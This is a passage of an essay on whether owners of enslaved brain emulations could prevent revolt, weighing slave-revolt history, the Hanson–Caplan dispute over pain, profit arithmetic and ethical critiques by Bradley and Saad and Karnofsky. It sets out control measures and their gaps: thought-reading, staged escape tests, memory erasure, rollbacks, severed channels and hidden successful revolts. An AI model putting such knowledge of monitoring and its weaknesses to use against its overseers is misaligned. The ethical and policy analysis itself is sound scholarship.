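Compared with historical slaveholders, owners of emulations would gain most in terrain and physical force. Emulations would have no marsh to hide in and no advantage from outnumbering their guards ten to one. The controls would do much less about quarrels among owners, which played a part in the most successful revolts.

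### From rare revolts to none

Some historical evidence suggests that stronger control reduces revolt. In most parts of the United States, armed whites were the majority, and revolts were small. Russian serfs lived in their own villages, often far from their owners, and hundreds of thousands or even millions joined what Soviet historians call the "peasant wars". Woodward judged the Russian revolts much bloodier than the American ones. In 1825 the Russian government needed seven regiments to round up 2,813 runaway serfs in the Urals.

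Yet slaves revolted most often on slave ships, where control was extremely tight. Crews chained the men, locked them below deck and pointed guns at them, and captives may still have revolted on one voyage in ten. If a ship held captives for six months, counting the wait on the African coast, the chance of a revolt was about 19% a year, far above the rate on American plantations.

Slave-ship crews used so much force partly because they expected strong resistance. The captives had lost their freedom recently, and almost two-thirds of revolts took place while the ship was still in African waters. Plantation slaves born into slavery had families to lose and had seen earlier revolts fail. Enslaved copies of a free volunteer might be more like the captives on ships, since each copy would remember being free.

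Captives from some parts of Africa revolted much more often than others. Those from Upper Guinea, in the far west, were about 10% of the captives shipped but accounted for 40% of revolts. Those from the Congo and Angola were nearly half of the captives shipped but accounted for 10%. Per captive, revolts were almost twenty times as common among those from Upper Guinea. Richardson's *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (2017) traces such differences to politics in the regions that supplied the slaves, and finds that failures of management on the ships cannot account for them.

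Traders responded by avoiding Upper Guinea, as an owner of emulations might avoid a rebellious original. But they bought more slaves there between 1751 and 1775, when wars had disrupted other markets. An owner who badly needed a rare skill might likewise accept a risky original.

Control was also uneven on ships and plantations. Crews thought women were harmless, so they restrained women less than men and often kept them near the weapons. Some women then passed weapons to the men. Enslaved coachmen, deacons and soldiers had some freedom because their work required it. In each case, slaveholders had much less control over the people best placed to help a revolt than over the average captive. Likewise, an owner could closely watch every emulation that checks forms and still have to give an emulated engineer access to the machines.

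Even the low American rate would mean frequent incidents at the speed of emulations. Slaves in what became the United States lived a combined total of roughly 180 million years, based on census figures and estimates for the colonial period. Aptheker's 250 incidents come to about 1.4 per million of those years. The example firm's workers live a billion subjective years each calendar year, so at the American rate the owner would face about 1,400 incidents a year, or nearly four a day. If only a tenth of Aptheker's incidents were serious, the owner would still face about 140 serious incidents a year.

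This comparison is crude because it ignores resets and the similarity between copies. But to bring the expected number of revolts down to one a year, the owner's controls would have to work 1,400 times as well as those of the American South. They might, but the rarity of American revolts doesn't show that they would, and even then revolt would still be possible.

Owners may also fail to notice that a revolt has succeeded. In 1805 the American captain Amasa Delano boarded the *Tryal*, a Spanish ship in distress off Chile. The slaves on board had taken over the ship, killed many of the Spaniards and forced the surviving crew to act as if nothing had changed. Delano spent most of the day on the ship without realising who was in command. He found out only when the Spanish captain jumped into Delano's boat as it was leaving.

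## Whether owners would use so much control: costs, incentives and law

An owner who could pause, read, alter and test every worker would still have to pay for that control. Each emulated guard or listener takes up hardware that could run another worker, and workers who live in fear may do worse work. An owner who wanted profit would use total control only if it earned more than hiring free emulations or giving slaves more say over their own lives.

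### Four ways to divide the rights

In his 2016 review of slavery on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats control of a worker's pain, her actions and her income as separate property rights. He describes four packages that allocate these rights differently.

| Package | What the owner keeps | Historical example | What it could mean for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Pain, actions and income | Mining, picking cotton | The owner sets every task and punishes slow work |
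| Mixed control | Final authority and much of the income, with pain only rarely | Domestic slaves, skilled slaves | She decides how to do the job and saves part of what she earns |
| Debt | A fixed payment or a share of her income | Many slaves in southern US cities | She chooses her work and her computer, and pays the owner regularly |
| Ransom | Nothing, after the sale | Captives whose families bought them back | Her fellow copies buy her, and she may owe them the price |

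Hanson thinks full control works best for simple jobs. In complex jobs, the worker knows things the owner does not, and the owner needs the worker's attention, judgement and creativity. He therefore expects mixed control or debt to be more efficient for most emulations. He also doubts that these looser arrangements would work much better under slavery than under freedom, because slavery hurts motivation. Some jobs might still suit full control, and if slavery were legal, copies of one productive slave could fill all of them.

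Historically, slaves also got looser terms when they could easily commit sabotage or escape. An owner who could prevent both would have one less reason to offer such terms, but would still need the worker's judgement.

The looser packages of control depend on promises, and an owner's promises are hard to trust when he can roll a worker back to an earlier saved state. Suppose an owner offers a worker her freedom after ten years of good work. In the ninth year, he could restore her to her state on the day of the offer and make it again. A worker who knows this has little reason to work for the reward. To make the offer credible, the owner might have to let an outside court or trustee keep the records and forbid the rollback, which would give up part of his control.

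### Pain for effort, rewards for care

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) gives an economic model of when slave owners use pain. It distinguishes work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. Pain can make a worker carry more ore, and an overseer can easily check how much she carries. But fear makes delicate work worse, and a resentful worker can spoil it without getting caught. An owner who offers rewards gives up part of the output, but the worker then has a reason to do the job well. In this model, the owner therefore does best to use pain and close supervision when effort matters most, and rewards when care matters most.

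The silver mines of colonial Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, fit this pattern. Forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while skilled free men cut it from the seam. The Chocó region of Colombia, where many enslaved miners gained their freedom, also fits, because they were separating precious metal from loose deposits, which takes more care than strength. Hanson lists galley rowing as an example of full control, yet Fenoaltea notes that the best arrangement of oars required skilled rowers.

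Owners also have more reason to avoid angering workers who can damage valuable property. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South worked with about $200 of property that carelessness or malice could damage, a quarter of the average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, one slave could tend improvements worth about five times his own price. An emulated engineer might look after software worth far more than her hardware, so by this reasoning her owner should be especially wary of angering her.

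Some of the evidence that fear ruins careful work is weak. Fenoaltea quotes a claim that at most a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. The figure probably comes from the American officer S. L. A. Marshall, whose data many historians distrust. It is still plausible that fear ruins careful work, and this matters a great deal for emulations because they would do little physical labour. Even checking forms takes care. An owner could catch careless checkers by giving the same form to two copies of an emulation, but doing this for every form would double the cost.

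### The dispute over pain

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argued that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain, so it probably doesn't motivate their workers well. Caplan replied on Econlib that free workers would quit if an employer tried it, but slaves cannot quit. His objection is a good one, because the absence of pain from modern offices is weak evidence of what would happen if nobody could leave.

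Caplan cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. They also hoped for large rewards, had a design that spies had obtained from the United States, and in many cases sincerely wanted to defend their country. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev may be a better example for Caplan, since he led the design of a successful bomber while a prisoner. But the Soviet authorities freed him in 1941, so he too had something to gain. These cases suggest that frightened people can do excellent technical work, at least for a few years and when success brings a reward. They don't show whether the same people would have done better without the fear.

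Hanson thought the best comparison for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive today, and asked who believed that torture would make such people more productive in the long run. Caplan replied on Econlib that he did, if they couldn't quit. He thought historical slaveholders also used rewards because they couldn't tell what each slave was capable of. An owner who doesn't know this will set some quotas too high, and then has to punish people who did their best. In Caplan's example, an owner who executes everyone below the 90th percentile of output kills 90% of his slaves. He expected owners of emulations to make this mistake far less often, because they would know their workers well.

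This is more convincing for work that many copies repeat than for new work. An owner who has 10,000 copies checking similar forms can learn what a reasonable quota is. But the owner can't know how long an engineer should take to find a fault that nobody has seen before, and a harsh deadline gives the engineer a reason to hide the fault.

Commenters on a later Econlib post disagreed about whether slaves would be less productive than free workers. John Hare described employing a man on work release from prison, who did not dare disagree with him because any complaint would send him back to a cell. The man worked better after his release. Hesse Kassel argued that slaves should be at least as productive as free workers, since an owner can offer every incentive an employer can, and more. But the power to punish can weaken the other incentives. A worker may stop trusting promises or reporting mistakes.

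An owner could settle part of this dispute by threatening one of two identical copies of an emulation and comparing their work, but the comparison would not reveal sabotage that damages a customer's software years later.

Another commenter, on Overcoming Bias, argued that it makes little difference who owns the right to inflict pain, because if the threat of pain raises output, competition will favour free emulations who pay a service to monitor and hurt them. Hanson answered that selection was strong and slavery was possible throughout ten thousand years of farming, and that most wild animals are not constantly in pain. The commenter replied that wild animals live under a constant threat of pain, and that monitoring workers was much harder in the farming era. Hanson did not think monitoring had been very expensive, since owners with full control had used pain a lot. A free emulation could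 at least cancel the service, but she might lose her job if her rivals kept using it and it raised their output.

### Scarce labour as a reason for bondage

An owner gains little from slaves if free workers are almost as cheap. Domar (1970), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, based a theory of this on the history of Russia, where the government gave land to its soldiers and expected peasants to support them. If land is free and peasants can move, they will farm for themselves unless a landlord pays them as much as they could earn alone, which leaves the landlord nothing to live on. Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. If the government wants such a landowning class while land is plentiful, it has to stop the peasants from leaving.

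When land is scarce and people are plentiful, competition for work pushes wages close to subsistence. A landowner can then hire free workers for about what it costs to feed slaves, and doesn't need guards. Domar thought scarce labour led to serfdom only if the government also sided with the landowners.

Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarises historians' well-known objection to Domar's theory. The Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, but serfdom then declined in western Europe because peasants could leave for empty farms or workshops in towns. Klein and Ogilvie tested the theory on more than 11,000 villages in Bohemia in 1757, and found that landlords generally forced peasants to do more work where labour was scarcer. Scarcity seems to have two opposing effects. It gives lords more reason to coerce workers, but it also gives workers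 better places to go. An emulation confined to her owner's computer cannot leave, so for her the first effect could easily be stronger.

### What enslaving one emulation would earn

Suppose hardware and power for one emulated worker cost 1,000 a year. If a free emulation charges 1,001 for a year's work, enslaving her saves the owner at most 1. If she charges 10,000, it saves up to 9,000. In general, the owner gains W − C − M − L, where W is the free emulation's wage, C is the cost of running her, M is the cost of monitoring her and L is the value of work lost because she is enslaved.

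The example firm would need about 67,000 emulated listeners to follow everything its million workers say. If a listener costs as much to run as a worker, M is 67 per worker.

| Free emulation's wage | Gain before monitoring and lost work | Gain after paying the listeners | Share of her output the owner could then lose and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1 | −66 | None |
| 1,100 | 100 | 33 | 3% |
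| 2,000 | 1,000 | 933 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,933 | 89% |

At a wage of 1,001, the owner could not afford most of the controls described in earlier sections. Annual staged tests for workers copied in large numbers would cost about 0.3 per worker, which leaves some profit. But the investigators who question suspects would cost 1.4, and rolling back 1% of the firm's work every week would cost 10. If an alarm led the owner to halt all the workers for nine hours in a year, the lost output alone would cancel the year's gain.

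A commenter on Overcoming Bias made this argument with a similar margin, and concluded that emulations' best protection against slavery was the difficulty of profiting from punishment. Another commenter called Hanson's world the Domar model pushed to absurdity. Because the margin is so small, even a slight customer preference for free workers or a small legal obstacle would make slavery unprofitable.

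But the same calculation could favour slavery. If enslaved workers produced 1% more than free ones, an owner who paid nothing for monitoring would gain 11 per worker instead of 1, and could undercut every firm that hired free emulations. If they produced 1% less, he would lose 9. With wages so close to running costs, even a small effect of coercion on output would matter more than the wages saved. Which kind of firm survived would then depend largely on whether Caplan or Hanson is right about pain.

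### When the temptation would be greatest

How long wages would stay above running costs depends on how freely people can copy emulations. Hanson and Hughes (2007) discussed this in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, after the bioethicist James Hughes criticised Hanson's 1994 paper. Hanson said that wages could stay far above the cost of making uploads only if the vast majority of uploads were prevented from existing. Otherwise, new copies would compete for the work until wages fell.

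The incentive to enslave emulations would therefore probably be strongest early on. At first, a human-speed emulation might cost more to run than a human worker earns. Once hardware became cheap enough, the few firms with usable scans could sell emulations' work at nearly human wages and pay only for computers, until rivals made enough copies to bring the price down. An owner in that period could switch an emulation off or cut her connections, but might not yet know much about reading or editing her mind, which would be the best means of preventing revolt.

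Some emulations might remain expensive later. A group of copies with a rare skill could keep its wages high by refusing to make more copies, which would give a rival good reason to steal one of them. Limits on copying could also keep wages high and encourage theft, though they might seem to protect emulations. Hanson preferred taxes to a ban on uploads. But if the government taxed every copy 500 a year, a free emulation would have to charge at least 1,500, and a hidden slaveholder who paid no tax could gain almost 500 from each worker.

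Owners' patience also matters. In his review for Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that a short-term focus, often the result of high interest rates, led owners to work slaves to death, which caused more revolts. *The Age of Em* assumes an economy that doubles every month, which Caplan calls its "single craziest claim". Interest rates would be enormous by today's standards. But a worker at 1,000 times human speed would live through 83 years in that month, so the rate would be only about 0.8% per subjective year. Her owner could offer rewards that took decades of her time to pay off. An owner of workers at human speed would be much less patient. Either owner could replace an exhausted worker from a snapshot, so neither would have to protect her health to keep her skills.

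### Free emulations who cannot pay the rent

An owner of computers could get much of what a slaveholder wants without owning anyone. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined a legally free emulation, brilliant and full of initiative, who rents the processor time she runs on. The landlord can take nearly everything she earns, because she can't run without the processor. If a copy of a more productive emulation offers a higher rent, the landlord replaces her with that copy, and she dies. Fear of this makes her work hard, so the landlord doesn't have to read her thoughts or punish her.

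Hanson replies that emulations who fall behind could run more slowly and remain free. If running costs are proportional to speed, an emulation who costs 1,000 a year at 1,000 times human speed would cost 1 a year at human speed. But if she earns 1,001 a year, she can save only 1 per calendar year, which she experiences as a thousand years of work. That would pay for one year of retirement at human speed, and her memory would probably cost extra.

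A free emulation who refuses to work loses her home, and her landlord can rent the space to someone else. A strike would therefore succeed only if it included nearly everyone who could be copied into the empty places. But a free emulation can usually move to another landlord, sue her current one, or discuss politics with other tenants in private. These freedoms let her improve her position without a revolt, and a landlord might accept them to avoid the costs of slavery.

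### Whether people would care

Caplan believes that sympathy prevents a great deal of slavery today. On Econlib, he wrote that the United States would not invade and enslave Canada even if doing so were profitable. He doesn't expect this sympathy to protect emulations, because people would see them as machines. He thinks people would treat them worse than non-human mammals, more like video-game characters. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as people learn that someone who looks human is mechanical inside.

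Hanson replied that even if Caplan was right about the effects of sympathy, he could be wrong to be so confident that emulations would get so little of it. A commenter named Kenny objected that television episodes are extremely weak evidence and doubted that people would be harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and contact their local government representatives.

There is a little experimental evidence that some people hesitate to switch off a machine that pleads with them. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to switch off a small humanoid robot after working with it. For 43 of them, the robot used a few recorded lines to object and beg to stay on. Thirteen of the 43 left it running, and the others took longer to switch it off than people who had heard no plea. A faithful emulation could make a much better case for herself than this simple robot did, and her family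 might recognise her.

But the owner could prevent anyone from hearing her. Cutting a worker's outside connections to stop her from escaping would also stop her from calling a journalist or a friend. Customers would see only her finished work. Those who did hear her might be less sympathetic than most people, since Caplan notes that slaveholders chose field overseers for their lack of sympathy.

Caplan's prediction is also mainly about biological humans. If emulations did most of the managing and voting, few of them would doubt that an emulation could suffer. They might still tolerate the enslavement of other clans, as people have often tolerated the enslavement of other people.

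Owners may also want control for reasons other than profit. In Overcoming Bias' *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson later described reading a collection of advice that slaveholders in the American South had written for one another. He had believed that the worst harm of slavery there came from using threats of pain to get more simple work done, but the collection made him reconsider. Many southern owners also interfered in their slaves' marriages and worship. An owner who enjoyed that kind of power might pay for more surveillance than the work required, even if it reduced his profit.

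### The wrongs involved in making an emulation safe

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe how a company might make an emulation obedient, and argue that nearly every step would wrong the emulation. In their example, the company builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. She takes millions of subjective years to become coherent. The company then lets her believe she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory of it, adjusts her mind and tries again. For office work, it often starts her in a state where she believes she has just returned from a holiday.

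Most of the wrongs on their list correspond to a control that an owner might use against revolt.

| Control | Wrongs that Bradley and Saad identify |
|---|---|
| Deleting copies | Destruction |
| Recording speech and reading thoughts | Surveillance |
| Punishment, simulated drugs and edits | Suffering, brainwashing, stunting of abilities |
| Staged tests | Deception |
| Cutting outside channels | Confinement |
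| Forced work without rights | Exploitation, disenfranchisement |

The tenth wrong is creating her for such a life. The two philosophers argue that a company would have to avoid or justify all ten wrongs, as well as any that humans cannot yet imagine. They do not predict that emulations will typically be treated like Emma, or claim that nobody could ethically make an emulation safe.

In their view, paying Emma would not be enough, because she had no chance to seek other work and never freely agreed to do this work. Giving her great pleasure would not cancel the wrongs either, and it could not help the copies already deleted. Her consent would mean little if the company had shaped the values that led her to give it. She also could not give informed consent while the company was deceiving her.

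The argument about consent is weaker for a copy of one volunteer, who brings her own values. Before the scan, the volunteer could agree to occasional tests without knowing when they would happen, much as people agree to psychology experiments that involve some deception. But the copy may later change her mind, and an owner who then refuses to release her can no longer rely on the volunteer's consent.

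A company might also say that if it fell behind, rivals would treat emulations even worse. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse helps create the race it describes, since every company can use it.

They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's below 1%, and that even a 1% chance would require a justification. The example firm's workers live a billion subjective years per calendar year, so a 1% chance that they matter as much as humans would mean an expected ten million years of human slavery annually. An owner who called this risk acceptable would be tolerating far more risk than regulators allow an airline or a drinks company to impose.

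### Control that could last

Economic arguments against total control apply to owners who want useful work. A ruler who wanted only to stay in power could accept a much poorer and more isolated population. Karnofsky warns in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that such a ruler could program a virtual world to reset to an earlier state whenever someone else was about to take charge or the dominant religion changed. The people inside would not age or die, so the regime might last as long as its computers did.

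This method would not require mind-reading, because the software would react to a change of ruler rather than to plans for one. It is probably the most serious version of the claim that control of the hardware makes revolt impossible. But someone outside could still destroy, hack or alter the server. Karnofsky points out that this might stop mattering if the server were in space, light-years from anyone who wanted to intervene. Until then, the ruler would need allies or machines to defend the server. A firm could not isolate its workers so completely, because it has to receive their work and give them new tasks.

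Karnofsky thinks the same technology could protect people. The designers of a virtual world could program it so that no inhabitant could hit or shoot another and no dictator could take power. He therefore thinks the initial rules matter a great deal. If anyone who owned a server were allowed to run whatever they liked on it, including copies of other people, abuse could spread very quickly.

### Protections that do not depend on revolt

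The authors who take this danger seriously do not expect emulations to free themselves. Karnofsky wants effective enforcement of basic human rights for all digital people. Bradley and Saad would prefer a worldwide halt to the development of advanced emulations and AI systems until there is an adequate plan for both safety and ethical treatment. In case this is unrealistic, they tentatively suggest four other policies:

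1. Ban particular designs, such as those that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities.
2. Fund research into safety, consciousness and moral interests, so that people know which systems need protection.
3. Tax mistreatment, in proportion to how many signs of moral status a system has.
4. Give legal protection to systems that merit moral consideration.

Suppose officials score moral status and mistreatment from 0 to 1 and set the tax at 10,000 times the product of the two scores. An enslaved human emulation would score close to 1 on both, so her owner would owe nearly 10,000, more than the 9,000 he could gain at the highest wage in the earlier example. A well-treated free worker would score 0 for mistreatment and incur no tax. A tax on moral status alone, which Bradley and Saad also mention, would make free workers more expensive and so increase the reward for hidden slavery.

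Any such tax or ban works only if owners expect to be caught. If an owner gains 9,000 a year from each slave and inspectors catch one slaveholder in ten each year, the penalty has to exceed 90,000 per slave to make slavery unprofitable. If he gains only 1 a year, a penalty of just over 10 is enough. The ASEAN Post's *The slavery incentive* describes how Spanish colonists in the Americas used debt bondage and supposedly just wars to get around bans on slavery, because slavery was too profitable for the law to contain. It suggests that further reductions in slavery may depend more on markets than on law.

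Hughes wanted redistribution, a basic income, and regulation to slow the transition. A guaranteed income would help a free emulation who could not pay her rent, but copying makes it hard to decide who should receive it. If the government paid every copy, people could make copies to collect the money. If it paid each family of copies a fixed sum, members of a large family would each get almost nothing. Hanson raised a version of this problem when he asked Hughes whether the most-copied uploads counted as poor, since each would have little money but their families would have the most members.

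A right to run slowly might cost less to provide, because slow emulations need little processing, though each still takes up memory. The government could limit the right to emulations who had worked for some minimum time, so that nobody could claim it just by making new copies. It would also need inspectors who could find out what was running on private computers and speak to the emulations there without the owner listening.
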